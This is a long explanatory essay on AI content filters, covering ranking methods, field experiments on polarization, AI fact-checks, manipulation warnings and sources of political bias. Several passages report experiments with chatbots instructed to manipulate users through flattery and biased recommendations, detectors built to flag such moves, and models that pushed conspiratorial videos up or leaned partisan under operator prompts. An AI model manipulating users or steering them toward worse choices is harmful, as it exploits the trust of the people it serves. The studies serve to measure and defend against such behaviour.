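The 15% threshold also depends on how the filter combines the two measures. Endorsement needs little weight here because its probabilities are larger and further apart than those for replies. When Carroll and colleagues combined two measures for film recommendations, they got better results by ranking the films on each measure separately and then combining the ranks. If a filter did that with these two posts, A would rank first on replies and B first on endorsement, so endorsement would need more than 50% of the weight for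 B to win. An engineer could make that change for sound statistical reasons without noticing that it moves the alarming post back to the top.

The main weakness of later endorsement is that there's so little data on it. If someone sees 200 posts a day and rates three, the filter gets her considered view of only 1.5% of them, while it can record whether she replied to each one. Forethought adds that people may be bad at judging afterwards what was useful, and that a good system needs a lot of data about long-term preferences, which may take a good system to collect. The threshold is sensitive to poor estimates. If B's true chance of endorsement is 30% and not 60%, B deserves first place only when endorsement has more than 41% of the weight. A filter that assumes 60% and gives endorsement 20% of the weight would put B first by mistake.

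Forethought suggests starting with people who want such a feed enough to put up with clumsy surveys, and using a few detailed interviews to interpret behavioural data, which is easier to collect. This seems sensible, but people who volunteer to review their reading habits may not want the same things as everyone else.

### Requests in ordinary language

A filter could also let users say what they want. CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll and colleagues built, adds one more term to the usual score. If *r* is a user's request, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", then

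new score = usual score + *w*(control) × *v*(user, item, *r*)

where *v* estimates how well the item satisfies the request. The operator, or perhaps the user, sets *w*(control). The usual score remains because people describe only a small part of what they like.

Computing *v* is the hard part. Asking an LLM would take one call per item for each new request, and a large platform may have billions of items. The researchers instead had an LLM judge how well films matched 220,000 simulated preferences, then trained smaller models to approximate its answers. The system can process each film in advance, so a new request needs only one quick computation. This also lets the request influence which items the system fetches. Reordering a shortlist would not help a user who asked for calm posts about the library if the shortlist contained only angry ones.

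This method needs little data from the user, but it relies on an LLM to judge what satisfies a request. For the request above, the LLM has to decide what counts as respectful and what the user's own perspective is. The results can also be odd. For the request "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec returned two Shrek films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. A ranked list fills all its places without marking where the good matches end. That's harmless with films, but a parent who asks for urgent messages from the school and gets five results may assume that all five are urgent.

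In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, CTRL-Rec made people feel more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, without reducing engagement. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and people probably find it easier to say what they want from a film than from the news.

### Interviews about what a feed is for

Many people can't describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) calls this the articulation gap. Someone asks for "funny posts" without considering how much sarcasm is acceptable, or for "informative news" without deciding whether opinion pieces count. They often learn what they want only when they see a post their description should have excluded.

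The researchers built an LLM interviewer to bring up such cases in advance. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally which features make a post useful or unwelcome. The interview produces a written description, which another LLM step uses to select and rank posts from the social network Bluesky.

They tested it with 400 people, who first described their ideal feed without help. Some were then interviewed, while the others revised their descriptions alone using similar written instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly, so the questioning itself seems to help, beyond the chance to try again. Still, among interviewed people who had a preference, nearly four in ten preferred the feed they had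 described without help.

An interview requires only some of the user's time, and participants didn't find it significantly burdensome. It will become less useful as the user's interests change, unless she repeats it. The interviewer also suggests directions and gives examples, so some of what it records may be its own suggestions that the user readily accepted. Users who like a new feed may not endorse it weeks later, so it would be useful to repeat this study with a delayed rating.

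### Reordering by a stated social aim

An operator can also instruct an LLM to rank for a purpose the user never asked for, such as showing a wider range of political views. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on YouTube's suggestions. Automated accounts replayed 9,848 viewing sessions, recorded from 97 US adults in 2021 and 2022, and collected the 30 videos YouTube suggested at each step. In each session, an LLM read short summaries of the last ten videos watched and of the 30 suggestions, then reordered the suggestions.

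When the prompt's only instruction was to match the user's viewing history well, the resulting lists were more relevant than YouTube's own but politically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had already watched such material. The third model, given the same prompt, did not, apparently because its own safeguards make it decline most openly partisan requests. An operator could therefore change what users see by switching models, without editing the prompt.

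A second prompt also asked for a broader range of topics and views, and told the LLM to rank conspiratorial or extreme political videos lower. All three models then gave such videos much less prominence. The lists were less relevant than those from the first prompt, but still more relevant than YouTube's. That's a surprisingly good tradeoff, but relevance was measured by similarity to what the person went on to watch, so it has the same weakness as other measures of engagement.

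This method needs only a user's existing viewing history and a paragraph of instructions. Its weakness is that people can disagree about what words like "extreme" mean. When two research assistants labelled videos as problematic or not, their agreement was only 0.44 on Cohen's kappa. An LLM prompt that the researchers used to measure such content was correct for 62% of the videos it labelled problematic. If the reranking prompt is about as accurate, more than a third of the videos it pushes down as extreme may be mislabelled.

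Without being told to, the ranking models also responded to different cues on different subjects. In synthetic tests, they mostly matched videos by topic when the subject was abortion or immigration, but by political side when it was elections. Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that writing the prompt is "a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default", much like setting weights. But a phrase like "preserve relevance" can mean something different to each model, while weights have definite values that people can compare and dispute.

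A filter can also have other aims, such as bridging, which favours items that get good ratings from people who usually disagree. Ghasemian and colleagues used records of past viewing, so nobody was shown the reordered lists. Only field experiments on live feeds can show how reordering affects people.

### Why a summary selects most strongly

All these methods leave the items intact, so a user who distrusts the order can still scroll down, whereas a summary replaces the items. An LLM that reduces a thread of 40 messages to three sentences has to select which facts matter, much as a ranking filter does, but it discards the rest and rewords what it keeps. There is also no published weight for "deadline" or "who disagreed" that the user could question.

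Checking a summary's sentences for errors doesn't reveal what the summary left out. The one-line digest of the library message contained nothing false, but it omitted the deadline. Someone who already knew about the vote would notice the omission, but the people who most need the summary are unlikely to, because they don't know about the vote.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, is one of the largest international tests of AI news answers. It involved 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* reports that 81% of the 3,000 answers had some kind of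 problem.

MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports the more serious failures:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions | 31% |
| Invented details or outdated information | 20% |

If errors were independent, someone who asked five such questions would have had only about a 5% chance of getting five answers without a significant issue. But the rate varied widely between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four gave a quarter of the answers.

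These figures describe the assistants of 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 probably invent fewer details. Sourcing may improve more slowly, because it also depends on which pages the assistant can search and how the product displays links. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether these predictions are right.

The EBU and BBC also have a stake in the findings, because they used the same report to argue that publishers need more control over how AI assistants use their content. That's a reason to want someone else to run a similar test, but a wrong attribution is still an error, and anyone with the original article could check many of the faults.

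The sourcing figure covers whether an assistant credits its sources properly, not how it chooses them. An assistant could quote one newspaper accurately in every answer about a strike and never report the union's own statement. A reader who followed every citation would still see only the newspaper's account.

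## Do these filters help the people who use them?

The most direct way to find out is to change what people see in their own feeds and survey them afterwards. Two research teams have done this with browser extensions, which can rearrange a feed without the platform's cooperation. Both found that AI-based ranking made people slightly less hostile to the other political party. Experiments on flags and AI fact-checks have found much larger effects, but mostly within a single sitting and on material the researchers had prepared.

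### Ten days with less hostility, or more

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied 1,256 X users in the months before the 2024 US election. (*Science* published the work in 2025.) When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where an LLM scored each political post on eight factors:

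- hostility to the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- a wish to keep away from the other side's supporters
- biased readings of politicised facts

A post that showed at least four of these counted as hostile. About a tenth of what participants normally saw did.

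For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, who could still reach them by scrolling. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were. All the measures below run from 0 to 100.

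| Difference from the control group | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Two degrees is a small change. Someone who would have rated the other party at 25 rates it at 27, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues point out that a two-degree change equals about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization, though this partly reflects how slowly the national average moves. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

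Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. The first treatment hid about 15 of the hostile posts a day (91%), while the second added about four (23%). Adding four therefore seems to have cooled people's feelings about as much as hiding 15 warmed them. The estimates are too imprecise to show that adding a hostile post has a larger effect than hiding one, but a few extra posts a day were evidently enough to change people's feelings.

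Few participants could tell what had happened. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing. This figure includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice, so it may overstate how well the change was hidden. It is better evidence that people who reported an effect described changes the researchers hadn't made.

The same method can raise hostility as easily as lower it. The LLM scores each post, and the operator decides whether a high score moves the post down or up by choosing the sign of a single weight in the ranking formula from the previous section. Users probably wouldn't notice, and an operator might not either, because neither treatment measurably changed likes, reposts or time on the site. An operator could also raise hostility unintentionally. Political posts in this study drew more engagement than other posts, so a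 feed that ranks by engagement probably shows more politics, including more hostile politics, even though hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

The researchers list several limits. Participants were American, identified as Democrats or Republicans (two-thirds were Democrats) and used X on a computer. Their feeds had to be at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

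### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. Their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose two of the ranking systems themselves and picked the other three through a competition among researchers. Each participant got one of the five, or the platform's normal ranking:

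- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
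- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the treated group will be less polarized than a random person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

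Part of that 1.5 came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. A reader who wants to get on better with her neighbours may welcome feeling warmer toward the other party but see no benefit in feeling cooler toward her own. Because the figure includes this cooling, it isn't directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees of Piccardi and colleagues, who counted only warmth toward the other party.

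This small effect could be due to chance, because Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one can easily look significant by luck. But all five rankers had effects in the same direction, and two of them (*Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*) were significant on their own, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. The result also fits the earlier one from X. By contrast, large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 tried chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found no effect on polarization either. The newer rankers probably had an effect because they assess what each post says, which was hard to do at scale before language models.

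Participants' reports of their experience on the platforms got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. The survey asked whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but note that both systems replaced political posts with material from accounts the user didn't follow, and may have removed posts that people valued. In their own summary for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, they add that they hadn't really tested the rankers on users first, and that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer".

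A filter that serves society doesn't always serve its user. *Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarization and also the largest reported loss in user experience. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had almost as large an estimated effect on polarization without a significant loss in experience, so the two aims don't always conflict. An operator has to measure both effects to know whether they conflict for a given filter.

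News knowledge didn't change, even with *Add News*, which could fill up to 15% of a feed with news. The quiz used to test it covered only five headlines, two of them altered to be false, so it could have missed a modest gain. The team also found no change in well-being, empathy between the parties or support for political violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Time on each site barely changed, falling by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rising by 19 seconds on X.

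Stray and colleagues think these rankers would have bigger effects if a platform adopted them. Their experiment couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users also tend to share less polarizing posts, and creators would have a reason to write for the new ranking. These arguments are sensible, but the experiment couldn't test them, and creators may only learn to imitate the qualities the ranking rewards.

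The team also argues that ranking has an advantage over one-off efforts, such as a conversation or a quiz, because it can run indefinitely. Those efforts reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but their effects wear off. The final survey suggests that ranking's effect lasts through several months of use, but the rankers were still running at the time, so the survey didn't measure what happens after someone switches them off.

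The sample limits how widely the results apply. Participants were recruited for heavy desktop use, 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, and the experiment covered an unusually tense American election. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison between them is fair, but the results cover only people willing to keep using a research extension.

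### Fact-checks that persuade even when they're wrong

The AI's accuracy matters more directly in fact-checking than in reranking, because a fact-check is meant to influence what people believe about the things they see. In a 2024 experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, along with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. But it confirmed only 15% of the true ones, called 20% false and was unsure about the other 65%. Overall, the fact-checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, and when the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less.

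That model is long out of date. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One chatbot had left-leaning news sources and a left-leaning persona, and the other had right-leaning equivalents. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each one with a chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbots' verdicts were right for 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the chatbot and the study.

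| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were somewhat less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because they already doubted the headline. The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. Verdicts from the opposing side's chatbot still swayed people, though a politically distant chatbot raised trust less when it confirmed a true headline that favoured the other party.

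We can use these numbers to estimate how much of the improvement since 2024 comes from better models. If readers always react as they did in these two studies, a chatbot that gets 85% of true headlines right and calls the rest false would raise average trust in true headlines by 0.65 to 0.77 points. One with the accuracy of ChatGPT 3.5 would change it by between −0.46 and +0.08. The second range is wide because an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines in the first study and slightly raised it in the second. Better accuracy alone could therefore make the newer tool look much better, even if readers have not become more discerning.

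The setting was also favourable. The chatbots could consult professional fact-checking sites, which had already covered all the false headlines and 38% of the true ones. Participants had to use the chatbot before rating a headline again, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. A filter that checks a local rumour an hour after it appears will have less evidence to use, but readers may believe its verdict just as readily.

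An AI's warnings may influence people partly because they come from an AI. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people warnings attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four kinds reduced trust in false information, and those attributed to an AI worked modestly better than the rest. This advantage applies to inaccurate filters as well as accurate ones.

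### Warnings about manipulation

Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings during conversations with a manipulative chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on its manipulative replies, and could click to see the tactic, how it might affect them and the possible motive behind it.

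People moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was pushing when they saw no warnings, and 3.3 points when they did, a reduction of 78%. This is by far the largest protective effect in this section, but no real filter could yet produce it this way, because the tags came from the manipulative chatbot itself, which the researchers had instructed to choose its tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers used an LLM to detect the tactics from the text, it agreed with two human annotators barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The experiment therefore shows what an almost perfect detector might achieve.

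*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a real detector. As 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot, it used flattery, biased recommendations and other manipulative moves at set points. In one version of the tool, a cartoon dog barked when an open-weight LLM detected such a move, and showed a warning that the user could dismiss. People who saw these warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the control group. At one point the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

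More demanding versions did no better. Users who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0% of the suggestions, and those briefed before the conversation followed about 60%. Neither figure was significantly different from the control group's. With only 30 people in each group, the study can't reliably rank these versions, but it doesn't support the idea that a filter should force its users to stop and think.

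The warnings changed people's choices but did not make them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never correctly flagged one. Those who had the dog may have seen no point in flagging messages it had already warned them about, but they also didn't report noticing more manipulation when asked afterwards.

### Does a warning make people distrust everything?

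Both results could also arise if the warnings made people wary of everything the chatbot suggested, because a person that wary would have avoided the bad hotel too. Smith and colleagues had no group that talked to an honest chatbot with the warnings switched on, so they can't say whether the warnings would have reduced belief in good advice just as much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report a compliance rate only for manipulative suggestions. In their group with dismissable warnings, roughly a third of the detector's alerts were false alarms on turns that the researchers had scripted as neutral.

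General wariness looks like protection when an experiment contains a lot of manipulation. All DISARM participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, and 10 of the 28 chatbot turns in the other study were manipulative by design. In an ordinary inbox, where nearly every message is honest, the same wariness would mostly make people doubt things they should believe.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that teaching people about manipulation in advance improved their judgement without making them distrustful in general. But these experiments mostly tested lessons about static material rather than live warnings, which are sometimes wrong. In the DISARM experiment, both groups' trust in AI assistants in general fell once they learned what the chatbot had been doing. The belief that assistants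 have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen the warnings. Losing trust may be a reasonable response to a manipulative chatbot, but it would also make people less receptive to an honest one.

The opposite error is to assume that anything without a flag must be sound. A 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate, which is known as the implied truth effect. Slightly more trust is justified. If 50 posts in 1,000 are manipulative and a filter catches half of them without any false flags, the manipulative share of the unflagged posts falls from 5% to 2.6%. But 25 manipulative posts remain, and they may well be the subtle ones that readers would have most trouble spotting themselves.

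An operator could reduce this problem by distinguishing "checked, nothing found" from "not checked". But readers may not treat an inconclusive label as neutral. In experiments by He and colleagues, an "unverifiable" label usually lowered trust, so disclosing the limits of a filter's checks could make readers doubt a lot of sound material.

### Do explanations teach people to spot manipulation?

If readers learned from a filter's explanations, they would depend on it less and catch more of its mistakes. Skeptik, the fallacy-marking tool described earlier, warns readers about similar arguments they may meet later, which is useful only if readers apply what they learned to those arguments.

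Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for this kind of learning over a month. Sixty-seven people judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that presented evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and afterwards judged new items alone. Accuracy improved by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. But by week 4, people's unaided accuracy on new items straight after a session was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

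This result is worrying, but it's weaker than it looks. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, before any help, and their performance there didn't change significantly. The decline appeared only right after people had used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still in the habit of waiting for its answer. Each unaided test had just four new items, and the items differed between phases, so some of the change could reflect harder items. The study gives fairly good evidence that the chatbot didn't teach people to detect fakes, but much weaker evidence that it damaged a skill they already had.

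The chatbot was designed to persuade, and a tool designed to teach might do better. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, in which training on emotional manipulation helped people identify it but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A filter that explains only the tactic may therefore not help readers judge whether a claim is true, since true claims can be written in manipulative language and false ones in calm prose.

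### The missing experiment

None of these studies followed people who had chosen a filter and kept using it. The field experiments assigned rankers at random and didn't tell people which one they had, which is good practice for measuring an effect but unlike using a product. The second study by He and colleagues came closest to offering a choice, letting 293 people pick one of the two chatbots for a session of about 20 minutes. Among them, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Choosing a chatbot didn't protect people from its mistakes. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 1.02 points, about as much as among people who had no choice.

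The results could improve or worsen over months of use. People get used to repeated warnings and start to ignore them, so the protection might fade. They might also come to trust the filter and stop checking it, so that its errors do more damage each month. But users who can adjust a filter might correct it, which participants in the field experiments could not do.

Researchers may soon have a chance to test whether these filters help. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let users of Bluesky and related apps pick or create their own feeds. Researchers could take a few thousand people who have all asked for the same filter, give it to half of them at once and make the rest wait six months. Comparing people who sign up with those who don't would prove little, because people who want a calmer feed probably differ from everyone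 else to begin with. Researchers could also mix in honest items to see whether trust in those falls, and switch the filter off for a week now and then to test people's unaided judgement. They should also ask what people missed. A parent who never saw the notice about the library vote might report a pleasant, calm six months, and questions about her feelings toward the other party wouldn't reveal that she had missed it.

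## Where does a filter's bias come from?

People who call a filter biased may mean that it makes too many mistakes, that its mistakes fall mostly on one side, that it picks one-sided material, or that it presents opinions as facts. These faults have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others and can make them worse.

### Four faults that share a name

The simplest source of bias is inaccuracy. Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked six LLMs to judge news websites in *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025). Of the sites considered reliable by NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, GPT-4o mini rated 32% unreliable. Even if those errors had been spread evenly across the political spectrum, a filter built on that model would have hidden a lot of sound reporting.

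A detector can also wrongly flag one group more often than another. The detector in the base-rate example wrongly flagged 10% of 950 honest posts. Suppose those posts are about the library's opening hours, with half from people who want to keep them (camp A) and half from people who want to shorten them (camp B). If the detector wrongly flags 6% of A's honest posts and 14% of B's, A gets about 29 wrong flags and B about 67. The overall rate is still 10%, so an operator who checks only that number will see nothing unusual. But if the errors are independent, an honest member of camp B who posts ten times has a 78% chance of getting at least one wrong flag, compared with 46% in camp A.

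An update that makes a filter more accurate can also make it treat the two camps less evenly. If an update cut the share of honest posts flagged to 2% for camp A and 12% for camp B, the overall rate would fall to 7%, but an honest post from camp B would be six times as likely to be flagged as one from camp A, up from just over twice as likely before the update.

A filter can be one-sided without making any errors. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes the sources that chatbots with web search cited when they checked claims. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of those sources as generally credible, but the mix skewed to the left. Someone who looked up every citation would find little to object to, because the problem is which sources the chatbots left out.

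A value judgement presented as a fact is harder to notice. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3, an LLM from Meta, gave the Bluegrass Institute's website a low credibility rating because it seemed to be a think tank with "a clear ideological bias". Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service, gives the site a high rating. The institute may well have an ideology, but whether that makes it less credible depends on how much one trusts people who argue openly for a cause. A reader who saw only the low rating would probably mistake it for a measurement.

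### What a model learns in training

Training text is the earliest place where these faults can enter. Loru and colleagues gave their six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked for verdicts without defining reliability, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. All six did well on the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, catching 85% to 97% of them. To compare errors by politics, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels. The models wrongly rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. (The journal *PNAS* published the final version as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*.)

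The researchers also asked each model to list the words on a homepage that had determined its verdict. For unreliable sites, the lists included political terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state", and right-leaning terms were more common in these lists than in those for reliable sites. A sober conservative newspaper shares some of its vocabulary with conspiracy sites, so a model that judges by vocabulary may underrate the newspaper's reliability.

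The models did almost as well without the homepages. Given only a site's address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the page and 0.79 with it. The models therefore seem to base much of each verdict on the site's reputation in their training text. All six models are far behind those of late 2026, and a current model that read a site's articles and looked up its corrections policy would probably do better. But that costs more than judging a site by its name, so cheap filters may keep relying on reputation.

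For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the public training data of three open model families (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used LLMs to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the documents from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, were political. There were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then compared the data's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions the models took on 239 statements from European voting guides. The two were closely correlated, at 0.88 on average.

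The researchers acknowledge that a correlation across eight issues can't show that the text caused the models' views. The pre-training datasets are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that each model would probably match another model's data about as well as its own. And because LLMs sorted the text, their own leanings may have affected the count. In a validation test, though, they missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance is larger. A separate count based on the politics of news outlets also found a left-leaning imbalance.

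Many detectors also learn from examples that people have labelled, so it matters who those people are. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about US elections. Their ideology was associated with whether they called a post speculation (0.27 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one) and, more weakly, with whether they called it hate speech (0.17). Conservatives tended to label fewer posts as speculation and more as hate speech.

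Majority voting doesn't remove such differences. Suppose 60% of liberals and 30% of conservatives would call a certain post speculation. A panel of three liberals would give it that label 65% of the time and a panel of three conservatives 22% of the time, so voting widens the gap from 30 points to 43. A detector trained on either panel's labels would look accurate when tested against that panel's labels.

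No single correction suits every group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A filter trained only on outsiders' labels would tend to miss some posts that Asian readers find harmful and flag some that Black readers consider harmless.

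Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, uses much less text than pre-training, and that text can be more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues had data from both stages for only one model family, OLMo 3. Its main pre-training data had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and its first fine-tuning set had 6.28. But the correlation between the data's positions and the model's rose only from 0.91 to 0.96, so most of the pattern was there before fine-tuning.

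Fine-tuning may also make a model more cautious about some parties than others. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested how models handle false claims about German parties. Where GPT had firm knowledge of the facts, it rejected false claims about the far-right AfD most often (57%), followed by those about the left-wing Die Linke (52%). Its rejection rate for claims about the AfD didn't rise steadily with its knowledge, which suggests it was generally cautious about the party. The paper calls this a notable political bias but offers no firm explanation. Training a model to be careful around extreme parties could produce this pattern. A fact-checking filter with the same bias would let through more falsehoods about mainstream parties.

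### What the operator adds

Operators usually steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each request. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test of these prompts on Grok, the chatbot then made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By July 11, 2025, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without those prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

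The reporters changed the instructions themselves, so this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It also shows how imprecise such instructions are. One told Grok to be "politically incorrect". Another told it to assume that some media information is biased, Fortune (2025) reported. About a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI presumably didn't intend that shift. In a filter, an instruction to distrust the media would also affect which articles get a warning.

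Instructions matter just as much for ranking. In the YouTube experiment by Ghasemian and colleagues, people who had been watching right-leaning videos were the group for whom conspiratorial or extreme videos took up as much as 35% of the top five places, weighted by rank, under the first prompt and no more than 15% under the second. The share was about 20% in YouTube's own order.

An operator also chooses which sources a filter may consult, or leaves that choice to a search tool. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. In October 2026, Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, to name one candidate to vote for in each US midterm race, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts for 479 races, with three attempts at each.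 When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers (97%) and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%).

GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so the models weren't simply picking likely winners. Their sources may explain part of the split. Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the result can't show that search made the difference. A model that already leans one way may also search for sources that share that lean.

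OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both companies' chat apps did refuse the question. But outside developers build filters on that interface, so a third party's filter may have a bias that the model maker's app doesn't show.

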